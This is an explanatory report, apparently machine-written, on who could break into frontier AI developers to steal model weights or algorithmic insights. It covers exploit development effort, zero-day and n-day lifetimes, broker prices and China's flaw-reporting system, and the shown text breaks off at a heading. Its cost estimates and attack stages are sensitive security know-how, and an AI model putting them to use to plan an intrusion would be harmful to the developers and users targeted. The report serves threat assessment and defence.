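# Who can mount advanced cyber intrusions against AI developers, and what such attacks cost

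## What an intrusion consists of and what AI developers have to lose

A cyber intrusion is unauthorised entry into an organisation's computer systems, usually to copy, change or destroy something inside. AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time) and hold the files that make up those models. These companies are attractive targets. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* quotes a spokesperson calling OpenAI one of the most targeted organisations in the world. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that when Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, it warned investors that states, state-sponsored groups and its own insiders might try to get at its data.

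Whether such an attempt would succeed depends largely on whether the attacker has the money, skilled people, time and access needed for the least demanding route into the developer that works.

### What there is to take

Most of the worry is about a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware. RAND, an American research organisation, calls the weights an AI organisation's "crown jewels" in its study of weight theft (RAND, 2024), which is the source of much of the field's vocabulary.

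The reason is that weights cost far more to produce than to use. A developer needs an enormous training run, the data for it and years of accumulated method to produce them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. These figures are from 2024 or earlier, and developers now spend far more. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Such contracts also pay for serving customers,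 so they don't show what one model costs to train, but they give some idea of the spending a thief would avoid.

All this money produces a set of weights small enough to fit on a portable drive. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. Developers may split the weights over several files and may use more or fewer bytes per parameter, but the order of magnitude stays the same, and RAND's estimate for GPT-4 was also in the terabytes. A copy of the weights is the product itself, whereas someone who wanted a rival's chip factory would have to build another one. The owner still has the original weights, so nothing visibly goes missing.

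RAND counts the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender, since a terabyte leaving a network is easier to notice and block than a document. That seems right, but developers can't simply keep the weights offline, because they sell online access to their models and the weights have to be available around the clock to the machines that serve customers.

Algorithmic insights are a more slippery asset: the methods and know-how behind a model, which sit in code, documents and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, convey their worth through the pace of progress. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. Over a year that compounds to a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8. On the same trend, a rival whose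 methods were two years out of date would need eight times the computing power for the same result, and stolen methods could close that gap. (The trend is an average over a whole field, and researchers published many of the advances behind it. What any one secret method is worth is much harder to say.)

A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to leak an insight. People who spoke to The Indian Express said that anybody with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many company projects. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. If the charge is true, he was collecting the company's secrets without having to break into a computer.

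Stolen weights and stolen insights are useful to different attackers. An attacker who steals weights has a finished model at once, even if they could never have trained one, but the weights lose value as the developer releases newer models. Insights are most valuable to an organisation that already has the computing power, data and staff to train its own models and can keep building on those insights. Access to weights also reveals some of the methods behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

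Intruders may also want credentials (such as passwords and access keys) and customer data. The filing that CBS News summarised mentions users' personal data and the company's financial information alongside its models. A criminal can sell such material or hold it for ransom without knowing anything about AI. An intruder who is after the weights mostly wants credentials as a way to reach them, because anyone using the right employee's login looks like that employee.

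An intruder might also alter something rather than steal it, such as the training data or the weights, so that the model behaves in a way that serves the intruder. This kind of tampering needn't move terabytes out of the network, so an alarm set to detect large transfers would miss it. Its cost has also been studied much less than the cost of theft. RAND acknowledged that a model's integrity matters but studied only theft, copying and mimicry. (Mimicry includes distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, and which may not require an intrusion.) Applying RAND's assessments to sabotage is therefore extrapolation.

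Anthropic delayed training a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of weights and intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In the same filing, the company warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. A month is a long delay in this industry, which suggests that Anthropic thinks a lot is at stake, although companies also like to look careful in a prospectus.

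### Flaws, exploits and the stages of an intrusion

Suppose a manufacturer has fitted thousands of apartment buildings with a front-door lock that opens when someone jiggles the handle in a particular way. The defect is like a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use to break a security rule. The jiggling technique is like an exploit, which is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something for the attacker. Many residents may know that the lock is loose, but hardly any could open it reliably in the dark.

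A burglar who uses the defect before the manufacturer has a fix is using a zero-day. Once the manufacturer ships a replacement part, the defect becomes an n-day, a vulnerability that has a fix but is still present in some systems. Burglars can keep using it wherever caretakers haven't fitted the part. The front door only leads to a hallway, so a burglar who wants the jewellery on the fourth floor needs another exploit to open the caretaker's key cabinet, and perhaps a third for the apartment. Several exploits used in sequence, each opening the way to the next, are called an exploit chain.

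A vulnerability can be a weakness in procedures or internal controls as well as a bug in code. NIST's *vulnerability*, an entry in the US standards agency's glossary, lists more than a dozen official definitions, and many of them include such weaknesses. For example, a caretaker who lends the master key to anyone dressed as a workman is a vulnerability, and so is an IT help desk that resets passwords for any caller with a plausible story.

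Usage of "zero-day" is less settled. NIST's *zero day attack* covers only previously unknown flaws, and TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)*, a trade reference, counts a flaw as an n-day once it becomes public. VITA's *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, from the glossary of Virginia's state IT agency, also includes flaws that have no fix yet. The definitions therefore differ on flaws that are public but not yet fixed. Defenders are at least as exposed to a flaw during that period as before it became public, so the wider sense is more useful for a threat assessment. In that sense, a zero-day is a vulnerability that someone exploits before a fix is publicly available.

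An exploit opens one door, and an intrusion is the whole burglary. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK, which sorts them by what the attacker is trying to achieve. For company networks the current version has 15 such aims, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Six of them are enough to follow an attack on an AI developer from beginning to end:

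- In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information for planning, such as who works at the company and which suppliers it trusts.
- First access is the point at which the attacker gets into the network, quite possibly on a machine of no importance.
- Gaining privileges means obtaining higher-level permissions than the attacker started with.
- Lateral movement is the passage from the first compromised machine or account to others inside the same organisation, in this case towards wherever the weights are.
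- Exfiltration is the copying of data out of the victim's systems.
- Staying unnoticed means hiding all this activity or making it look like ordinary work, and the attacker has to keep it up for as long as the job lasts.

The order is loose, and an attacker may go round the middle stages several times.

RAND distinguished exploits from intrusions in its own assessment. When it asked experts how feasible various attacks were, it counted an attack as a success only if it brought the attacker closer to the model weights. A flaw that let someone run code on a random company device, with no useful permissions, did not count. The same test is useful for judging headlines about a "hacked" AI company.

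### The cheapest route that works

RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine groups. Only one group consists of running unauthorised code. The others include stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery and even military takeover. Defending well against one kind of attack does little to stop the others, and an attacker needs just one combination that works. If one attempt by some route costs c and succeeds with probability p, the attacker should expect to make 1/p attempts and spend c/p. The cost of getting in is therefore the smallest c/p among all routes open to that attacker.

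In a hypothetical example, a technical attack that costs $1 million and works one time in four has an expected cost of $4 million. If bribing an employee has an expected cost of $2 million, then the cheapest attack costs $2million, and making the technical attack twice as hard doesn't change that. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that a failed attempt doesn't alert the defender, so it understates the attacker's costs, particularly for bribery.

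The price of a component is only part of the cost of an attack. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an outsider full remote control of a device, but somebody still has to get the cable plugged into the right device. Costs also differ between attackers. A state that already owns the tools pays only the marginal cost of using them again. RAND's illustrative price for one kind of browser exploit is $500,000, which comes to $50,000 each if spread over ten operations, and an agency that built the exploit for some other purpose may regard it as free.

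RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 (an amateur) to OC5 (a state's top-priority operation). It grades protection by security level, from SL1 to SL5, and each level is meant to withstand the attacker grade of the same number. Security reviews placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on a five-level scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

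### Ability, intent and the public record

Being able to afford an attack is only part of what makes one happen. RAND asked its experts to judge three conditions jointly: that the vulnerability exists in the target, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to go ahead given the costs and risks. These are opportunity, ability and intent, and they multiply:

P(success) = P(opportunity) × P(ability, given opportunity) × P(intent, given both)

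It is useful to assess opportunity, ability and intent separately because they change at different speeds and rest on different evidence. A software update can remove an opportunity overnight. Ability takes years to build and tends to leave traces in budgets and recruitment. Intent can change in a single meeting, and outsiders mostly have to guess at it. A developer that relies on a capable state's lack of interest is therefore in a weaker position than one that the state could not break into if it tried. Cost estimates help in assessing ability, but they bear on intent only to the extent that high costs deter attackers.

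Repeated attempts can make a successful intrusion likely even when each one has only a small chance of working. If each of twenty independent operations has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

The public record offers only a limited check on all this, because it includes only attacks that someone detected and then disclosed. If defenders noticed half of all intrusions and published a fifth of those (again, invented rates), the record would include one in ten. MITRE currently catalogues 178 groups and 57 campaigns under company networks, all of which investigators detected and wrote up.

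The missing cases are unlikely to resemble the known ones, either. RAND notes that most of the persistent, state-grade intruders operate for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't verify that, and people who work on such attacks may be inclined to stress them. Still, it is hard to dispute that published cases underrepresent skilled attackers, who put much of their effort into not being found. A published case shows that an attack of that kind can work, but a lack of published cases is very weak evidence about the most capable attackers, because the record would look the same whether they had never tried or had succeeded quietly.

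## What it takes to find a flaw and turn it into a working exploit

Much of the public evidence on how skilled people make exploits comes from RAND's 2017 study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. In it, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart analysed 207 exploits that a private research group, which they called BUSBY, had developed between 2002 and 2016. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so they treated its stock of exploits as a stand-in for that of a capable state. The data leave out another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share, possibly including some of the best.

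All of these exploits date from before AI systems could help much with such work, so they give a baseline for how many human experts with conventional tools were needed and how long they took.

### Choosing a target and searching it

An exploit project begins with choosing a product to attack. Some buyers name a program and version, while others name an organisation and let the researcher choose. For an attacker interested in an AI developer, the best products are those that the company runs, that outsiders can reach and that give access to something useful. Choosing well takes knowledge of the target's systems more than programming skill, and a bad choice may not become apparent for months. One development group told RAND that about half of its finished exploits were never used.

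The researcher then needs a copy of the product to attack. That can mean buying licences or hardware and installing the software with its database and other dependencies, which can easily take a month before the search starts. Security consultants who work inside a client's network skip this step because the client has already set the product up. One company said its consultants found more zero-days than its research arm did. A malicious insider at an AI developer would have the same advantage.

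Software has many flaws. RAND cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, and 10 to 100 times fewer after thorough review. Even at the lowest of these rates, a program of ten million lines would contain about 300 bugs. Most bugs are useless to an attacker, though, so the hard part is finding a useful one.

One way to find a flaw is to read the program's code. If the vendor keeps the source code (the version that programmers write) secret, the researcher has to work out how the program works from the version that computers run. This is slow and takes years of practice, but it isn't much of a barrier to experts. Ablon counted 123 exploits for closed-source products and 74 for open-source ones in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the slides for her conference talk on the study. Stolen source code would make the work easier. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and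 colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's zero-days, describes an espionage campaign that targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, which the intruders could search for new flaws in those companies' products.

Automated testing, or fuzzing, means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. It needs computing power and somebody to build the test rig, which can then run day and night. An expert still has to sort the crashes, because many are duplicates or are no use for an exploit. RAND notes that fuzzing often finds different flaws from those people find by analysing code themselves, which is a good reason to do both.

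Researchers also compare the patched and unpatched versions of a program. The differences point to the flaw the vendor fixed, so this takes much less time than an open-ended search, but it normally yields only an n-day. Occasionally the fix is incomplete, or the same flaw remains unnoticed in another product, and the researcher gets a zero-day.

The average length of a search is hard to estimate. RAND started measuring only after a researcher had found a flaw and judged it worth exploiting, so its figures leave out the time spent searching, including every search that found nothing. This is the biggest gap in the baseline. Exploit developers generally regard finding a new flaw as more expensive than exploiting one. Many of them keep track of flaws they couldn't use and check them again when the software changes.

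### From a candidate flaw to a working exploit

Researchers next prove that an attacker can use the flaw by writing a proof of concept, a program that works in one case or on one version of the software. Writing one requires a detailed understanding of how the software handles memory and permissions, and a test machine on which the researcher can pause the software and inspect it at any moment.

Many promising flaws fail at this point. BUSBY's researchers once found a way to make a system run any program stored in a particular location, but they needed other flaws to put a program there. In other cases, a second bug crashes the software before an attacker can use the first, and some exploit developers have considered reporting such a bug to the vendor so that it gets fixed.

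In RAND's data, 14 per cent of the entries never got beyond a proof of concept. About half of those stopped there because the researchers lacked a capability or condition the exploit needed, and the rest because they already had enough exploits for the same code. The true failure rate must be higher, because the data leave out flaws that looked hopeless from the start.

A proof of concept needs much more work before an attacker would risk using it on a valuable target. The same exploit may behave differently on another version of the software, or on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) instead of a physical one. Some teams therefore list combinations of versions and configurations and test the exploit about a thousand times on each, which takes patience and a well-stocked laboratory. Even then, the laboratory can't reproduce the load and network delays of the real target, and some exploits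 allow only one attempt before the program they attack stops running.

Reliability is harder to achieve when an attack depends on a chain of exploits. If three exploits each work 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³).

Once BUSBY had a usable flaw, it took a median of 22 days to develop a fully working exploit. Almost a third of the exploits took a week or less, and 71 per cent took 31 days or less. A tenth took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955.

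Labour for this stage is cheap for a state or a large criminal group. RAND reports that the best researchers earned "mid-to-high six-figures". At an assumed $500,000 a year, 22 days of one person's time costs about $30,000, and a month of preparation brings the total to roughly $70,000. That excludes the search for a flaw and the failed projects, which could easily multiply the total. It is safer to budget for a whole team. Seven or eight such people would cost $3.5 million to $4 million a year in salaries. A company of that size might earn only $1 million to $2.5 million a year from exploits, which helps explain why most such companies also sold consulting or tools.

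There aren't many people to hire, either. Estimates of how many can write reliable exploits at the highest level ranged from 300 to 3,000. Many more people can find simpler flaws. More than 26,000 had signed up to Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws to the vendor), though ten of them had collected 23 per cent of all the money.

RAND concluded that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target, and that most of the price reflected scarcity and the exploit's value to the buyer. The labour figures support this for ordinary software, but much less convincingly for products whose makers have been trying since 2017 to make exploits expensive.

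### Keeping an exploit working

An exploit can stop working with the next software update, so someone has to test it against every new version and repair it if possible. This requires the same scarce experts and a laboratory that keeps up with the vendor's releases. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, a commentary on the exploit market, Ellis (2026) argues that within 12 to 18 months, maintaining an exploit for the best-protected products costs more than discovery and development combined. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it is consistent with how these products change.

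An exploit sometimes can't be repaired because the flaw it used is gone. In 21 of BUSBY's 207 cases, programmers had removed the flaw while revising the code, without anyone publicly identifying it as a security problem. In another 69, someone else had disclosed the flaw, usually with a patch.

RAND estimated that exploits last 6.9 years on average, from the discovery of the flaw to its public disclosure by someone else. A quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would last. The Intercept (2017) pointed out that neither severe flaws nor flaws in widely available programs were fixed sooner than others. But only 61 per cent of the exploits had the dates needed for the calculation, so there may have been too little data to reveal a pattern.

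The study also found that outsiders discovered and published about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the stock in a typical year. The figure was 0.87 per cent over 90 days and 40 per cent over the full 14 years.

The yearly figure of 5.7 per cent is lower than the average life suggests. If exploits die at a constant rate and live 6.9 years on average, about 13.5 per cent should die each year (1 − e^(−1/6.9)), more than twice as many. The gap is probably due in part to the 5.7 per cent being a median over many years, which a few years with unusually high rates hardly affect. It may also be that flaws which die tend to do so early, leaving those that last longer.

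Assuming that exploits die independently, the chance that all three in a chain survive a year is 84 per cent at the lower death rate and 65 per cent at the higher one. At either rate, an attacker with one or two spare exploits can plan an operation months ahead.

Neither figure directly shows whether a rival state has secretly found the same flaw, which is the question governments argue about. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this objection and adds that the data set is small and may be unusual. (The "VEP" is the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it finds.) Ablon and Bogart used public disclosure as a stand-in because they had no access to a rival's stock of flaws, and they admitted that this was a weak assumption. The limitation is serious for defenders, who cannot distinguish a flaw that two hostile states both hold from one that nobody has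 found.

Later data suggest that lifetimes depend heavily on the product. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, a RAND study by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, examined 233 publicly recorded flaws from 2014 to 2022, most of which attackers had exploited as zero-days. It estimated how long each flaw had been usable by counting from the last major release before its discovery to the release of a patch. The median was 63 days for desktop software (including browsers), 91 days for phones, 179 days for firewalls and similar security products, and 510 days for business infrastructure such as email servers and networking equipment. That last group contained only ten flaws, with lifetimes between 12 and 3,011 days, so its median is a rough guide at best.

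These numbers don't show that the life of an exploit has fallen from seven years to a few months. The later study covered only flaws that someone had caught and fixed, whereas 79 of BUSBY's 207 were still publicly unknown in the latest or last version of the product. The later study also measured each flaw's life from the most recent major release, although the flaw may have been older. Both choices make the measured life shorter. Ellis thinks, without having measured it, that 6.9 years is almost certainly too long for 2026, which is plausible given how often vendors now update their products.

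Because exploits have short lifetimes, keeping a stock of working ones is expensive. Tierney and colleagues simulated what the US Marine Corps would have to spend to keep at least five cyber weapon components, such as exploits or the programs they install, working at all times. They estimated $125 million to $375 million over five years, rising to about $625 million if the components were complex and every minor software update disabled something. These totals are illustrative because the study took its unit costs from an exploit broker's public price list. An attacker who wants to get into one AI developer once can avoid most of this expense, because the exploits only have to work until the job is done.

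### Why memory protection raises the price

Programs store data side by side in memory. If a program fails to check how much data is coming in, an intruder's input can overwrite neighbouring values and change what the program does next. This is one form of memory corruption. Ablon counted 110 cases of memory corruption and 67 logic errors in BUSBY's stock.

Memory protection usually blocks the easy ways to exploit such flaws without removing the flaws themselves. One method labels blocks of memory and halts the program if it tries to access a block using the wrong label. Vendors combine this with sandboxes, which isolate the parts of a program that handle untrusted material and give them very few permissions. An attacker may then need one flaw to take over the sandboxed code, another to escape the sandbox and a third to control the device. The attacker has to find each additional flaw, develop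 an exploit for it and keep that exploit working, and each one adds another way for the whole attack to fail.

Attackers adapt to new defences. According to Ablon, those that arrived around 2007 pushed BUSBY's researchers from one type of memory overflow to another but did not put them out of business. The researchers had to learn new techniques and give up old ones, which accounts for much of the added cost.

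The iPhone shows how far this can go. Apple said in 2025 that the only system-level attacks it saw on iPhones in real use came from mercenary spyware, the kind that companies sell to governments. These attacks relied on exploit chains that cost millions of dollars to develop. Apple's newest protection, Memory Integrity Enforcement, arrived with the iPhone 17, and the company expects it to make such chains far more expensive. It also raised the most it pays researchers who report complete attacks:

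| Type of attack | Previous maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, with no action by the user | $1 million | $2 million |
| Remote, with one click by the user | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Wireless, from close by | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Physical access to a locked device | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Escape from an app's sandbox | $150,000 | $500,000 |

Bonuses, such as those for defeating the optional Lockdown Mode, can raise Apple's top reward above $5 million. Apple pays much less for single links than for complete chains, which fits the idea that joining the links is a large part of the work.

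These rewards are what Apple offers people to hand over their work, so they don't measure what an attack costs. Apple also has a commercial interest in describing attacks on its products as expensive. Actual payments are far lower than the advertised rewards. The programme had paid a little over $35 million to some 800 researchers since 2020, or about $44,000 each. Still, Apple said it was raising the rewards to encourage research despite the increased difficulty, and it would have little reason to quadruple a payment that was still attracting enough work.

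Google's counts of zero-days also suggest that defences are improving. Charrier and colleagues recorded 15 in mobile operating systems in 2025, up from 9 the year before, partly because several exploit chains needed three or more flaws to do a single job. A rising count can therefore be a sign of better defences. Browsers accounted for less than a tenth of the zero-days Google tracked that year, a historic low, though this may also be because attackers have become better at hiding. Some attackers avoided long chains by settling for less access, such as to one app instead of the whole phone.

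An attacker doesn't have to go through a well-protected phone to break into an AI developer. Of the 90 zero-days that Charrier and colleagues tracked in 2025, 43 affected business software and equipment, the highest number and share on record. About half of those were in security and networking products. Common faults in these products included failing to check input or permissions properly, which attackers can often exploit reliably without the difficult work of manipulating memory. Many of these devices also can't run the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers. The price of an iPhone exploit chain is therefore probably much higher than the cost of breaking into a company.

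### Why n-days are cheaper

With an n-day, a flaw that is already public, the vendor's security notice names the product and usually the type of flaw, and comparing the unpatched and patched versions shows roughly where it was. The attacker can skip the open-ended search and has less reason to fear that the flaw will turn out to be useless, particularly if someone has published a proof of concept. The attacker also has less to lose if a defender notices, because the flaw is no longer secret. RAND acknowledged that the vast majority of cyber operations rely on n-days.

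The drawback is that the attacker has to act before targets install the patch. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that the first exploitation of a flaw now comes, on average, seven days before the patch is released. The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

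An average can be negative only if it includes zero-days, so this one doesn't measure how quickly attackers turn patches into n-day exploits. Suppose attackers use one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after. The average is minus seven days, yet a company that installs every patch within a day is exposed to the first flaw and safe from the second. The trend does show that monthly patching, which would have been faster than the average attacker in 2018, is now too slow.

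There are other signs that n-day exploitation itself has become faster. Charrier and colleagues report a shrinking gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its widespread use by several groups. They attribute this partly to groups sharing exploits. Something similar happened in 2025 with flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups used one of these flaws as a zero-day, and three more used it after the patches came out in July. The later groups could use public information about a flaw that the first two had to find or obtain in secret.

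Companies with more patches than they can install at once often start with the flaws that vendors and public databases rate as severe, but those ratings can be misleading. The public record described one flaw in BUSBY's stock as only a way to make a system stop responding, but BUSBY had been using it to gain higher-level permissions. A company that patched in order of published severity could have left that flaw until last.

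## Buying, requisitioning and stealing exploits

An attacker who can't develop exploits, or doesn't want to spend the time, can buy them. Some states also learn of flaws by requiring companies to report them to the government. Exploits sometimes reach people who neither made them nor bought them from their makers.

### What brokers advertise

Exploit brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. A few publish the most they will pay, and their top price for iPhone exploits has become the usual measure of the market. In 2015, Zerodium offered $1 million for a set of exploits that could together take over an iPhone remotely. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, later offered $3 million and raised its maximum to $7 million in 2024. By 2025, Operation Zero, a Russian broker, and Advanced Security Solutions, a new company based in the Emirates, were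 each advertising $20 million.

A rise from $1 million to $7 million in nine years is an increase of about 24 per cent a year (7^(1/9) ≈ 1.24). The $20 million offers are harder to compare with those prices. Advanced Security Solutions wanted a tool that could break into any smartphone through a text message, not just an iPhone. Operation Zero has to attract people willing to supply Russia, and its price probably compensates them in part for the legal risk.

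Even so, prices have clearly risen, and better defences are a large part of the reason. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, compares how the United States and China obtain exploits. People in the trade told DeSombre Bernsen that an exploit for a widely used product now takes six to eighteen months of full-time work, and that this has pushed up prices. She consulted about thirty experts, many of them anonymous. Many were her colleagues in the industry, and one was her husband, who runs a US military research programme on exploit chains. The study offers a rare view of a closed market, but much of its information comes from people who sell to governments and would like them to buy more.

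### Why an advertised price is not the price paid

The price a broker advertises is a maximum. A researcher gets it only for a complete exploit chain that meets all of the broker's conditions, and many researchers have only one of the exploits in a chain to sell. Brokers also get publicity from high offers, and outsiders can rarely check whether a broker has ever paid its top price.

A broker's price list also shows what the researcher might receive, which is less than the final customer pays. A former official of the White House's cyber office told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who doesn't know the market might sell a good bug for $100,000, and that a customer could end up paying $750,000 to $1 million for it. This is one person's illustration, not a measured average, but a gap that large doesn't require any middleman to make an extreme profit. If five middlemen each add 50 per cent,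 the price rises by a factor of 7.6 (1.5⁵).

Few sales are documented, and their prices are far below the headline offers. Emails leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, show that it bought an exploit for Adobe's Flash Player from a Russian researcher for $45,000. The FBI spent $900,000 to get into one locked iPhone in 2016, according to Senator Dianne Feinstein. Both deals are old and neither was for a remote iPhone exploit chain, so we can't infer from them what such a chain sells for today.

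### What the money buys

Much of an exploit's price is for exclusivity. Every additional user makes it more likely that a defender will notice the exploit, after which the vendor can fix the flaw for everyone. The researcher who sold the Flash exploit wanted three times as much for an exclusive sale.

Buyers who pay for exclusive use of an exploit can't easily check that they have it. DeSombre Bernsen reports that researchers increasingly find the same flaws independently, because a few large companies make most of the world's software. If someone else turns out to have the exploit, the buyer has only the seller's word that it was found independently and not sold twice. She concludes that governments can almost never be sure an exploit is theirs alone.

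Reliability also costs money. A failed attempt can leave traces on the target's device, so some government customers have an outside company test how often an exploit fails. The software vendor may fix the flaw during testing, and the testing company could steal the exploit, since it may be a competitor of the seller.

Finally, the customer may pay for support. Some companies offer a year's access to everything they find for a flat fee. Others sell a complete spyware system and promise to keep it working for an agreed period. Firms that sell such systems to governments, together with the exploits that install them, are called commercial surveillance vendors. The best known is NSO Group of Israel, which makes Pegasus. A government can use such a system without having exploit specialists, but a single exploit is of little use to a customer who can't build an operation around it.

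Money alone may not get a buyer into this market. Sellers generally need an existing government contract or a personal contact in the right agency to find buyers. A criminal group with $5 million would therefore have trouble buying from the more careful firms, though it might have less trouble with others. DeSombre Bernsen told Lawfare that researchers who sell through middlemen don't necessarily know who will end up using their work, especially when middlemen sell to each other.

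### Servers, browsers and network equipment

Brokers offer much less for most of the products that an AI developer runs. Zerodium's price list of January 2019 is old, but it allows a comparison because one buyer set all the prices at the same time:

| Target | Maximum offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by the user | $2 million |
| Windows computer, with no action by the user | $1 million |
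| Chrome browser, including escape from its sandbox | $500,000 |
| Apache or Microsoft web server | $500,000 |
| Microsoft Exchange email server | $250,000 |
| VMware ESXi, escape from a virtual machine to its host | $200,000 |

An exploit for a web server fetched a quarter of the iPhone price, and one for an email server fetched an eighth. The last row matters to any company that runs its software on virtual machines, because escaping from a virtual machine can give an intruder control of the underlying physical machine and everything else running on it.

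Browser exploits have become more expensive relative to phone exploits since then. In 2024 Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit and $3.5 million for a Safari exploit, about half its top price for an iPhone exploit.

Public prices are harder to find for exploits against firewalls and the gateways staff use to connect from home. Indirect signs suggest that these exploits are cheap. Google's review of 2025 found that simple faults were common in such products, and DeSombre Bernsen reports that exploits for web servers and such gateways soon reach even the less skilled Chinese groups.

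Exploit prices depend on demand as well as difficulty, so a low price doesn't prove that a product is easy to break into. Police forces and intelligence agencies want to follow particular people through their phones, which pushes up the price of phone exploits however hard they are to develop. But an attacker who wants to get into a company only has to pay the going rate for an exploit in a product the company uses. On these figures, a server exploit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or perhaps a few million at today's prices, plus whatever the middlemen add.

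### How China gets flaws without buying them

In July 2021 the Chinese government issued rules on security flaws, which took effect on 1 September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). Much of what they require is routine. Companies must ensure that flaws in their products are patched promptly and help users take precautions.

The controversial part of China's rules is a duty to report flaws to the state. Companies doing business there, including foreign ones, must tell the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering a flaw in their own products or in products they use, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council study of where the reports go. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Chambers, 2026), a legal guide, gives 48 hours as the current limit.

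Few vendors can write, test and distribute a patch in two days. If a patch takes 60 days, the government knows about the flaw for 58 days before anyone can fix it. According to DeSombre Bernsen, the rules also forbid researchers from publishing proof-of-concept code, while the ministry encourages companies to include it in their reports. Such code would save an attacker some of the work of turning a flaw into an exploit.

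Cary and Del Rosso traced how a report could reach people who carry out attacks. The industry ministry has to share it with the national police and China's computer emergency centre. The centre runs a database whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor linked to the hack of Anthem, an American health insurer.

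This shows who has access to the reports, but not what they did with any particular one. Microsoft saw Chinese groups using more zero-days in the first year of the rules and thought the rules were the likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, states without qualification that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government.

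The MSS also has its own database, which is harder to justify as a defensive measure. The ministry requires its 151 partner companies to supply flaws. Cary and Del Rosso estimate that these companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and hand over at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. Even at $100,000 each, the price the uninformed researcher received in the former official's example, 141 critical flaws would cost about $14 million a year.

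Someone still has to turn these flaws into working exploits, and many of them will be no use to an attacker. But the state avoids the costly search for them. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* concludes that the whole system probably sustains one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws. Recorded Future sells security intelligence, and outsiders can't count the reserve, but the numbers that Cary and Del Rosso found make the conclusion plausible.

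### Hacking contests

Contests are another source of exploits. At Pwn2Own, the leading Western competition, researchers win prizes for breaking into real products, and the flaws go to the vendors, who fix them. Chinese teams stopped taking part after their government restricted travel to foreign contests. (Cary and Del Rosso date this to 2017, DeSombre Bernsen to 2018.) China started its own contest, the Tianfu Cup, in 2018.

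DeSombre Bernsen writes that flaws from the Tianfu Cup, China's hacking contest, went straight to the national police, which used them against Uyghurs and other minorities. When an entry wasn't ready for use, the police passed it to private firms to finish. The state got the work of the country's best researchers for some prize money.

Contests also help with recruitment. China's ten largest national competitions average more than 11,000 participants, while the main contest that the US government supports gets about 2,000. But most participants in either country will never write a reliable exploit. War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets* argues that China depends on a fairly small pool of elite civilian hackers to find the important weaknesses.

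Chinese researchers still report flaws to foreign companies. They supplied 27 per cent of those reported to the reward programmes of Apple, Android and Microsoft between 2017 and 2023. American analysts suspect that China's security services tolerate this because talented people want international recognition and might otherwise leave the field.

### How the United States buys

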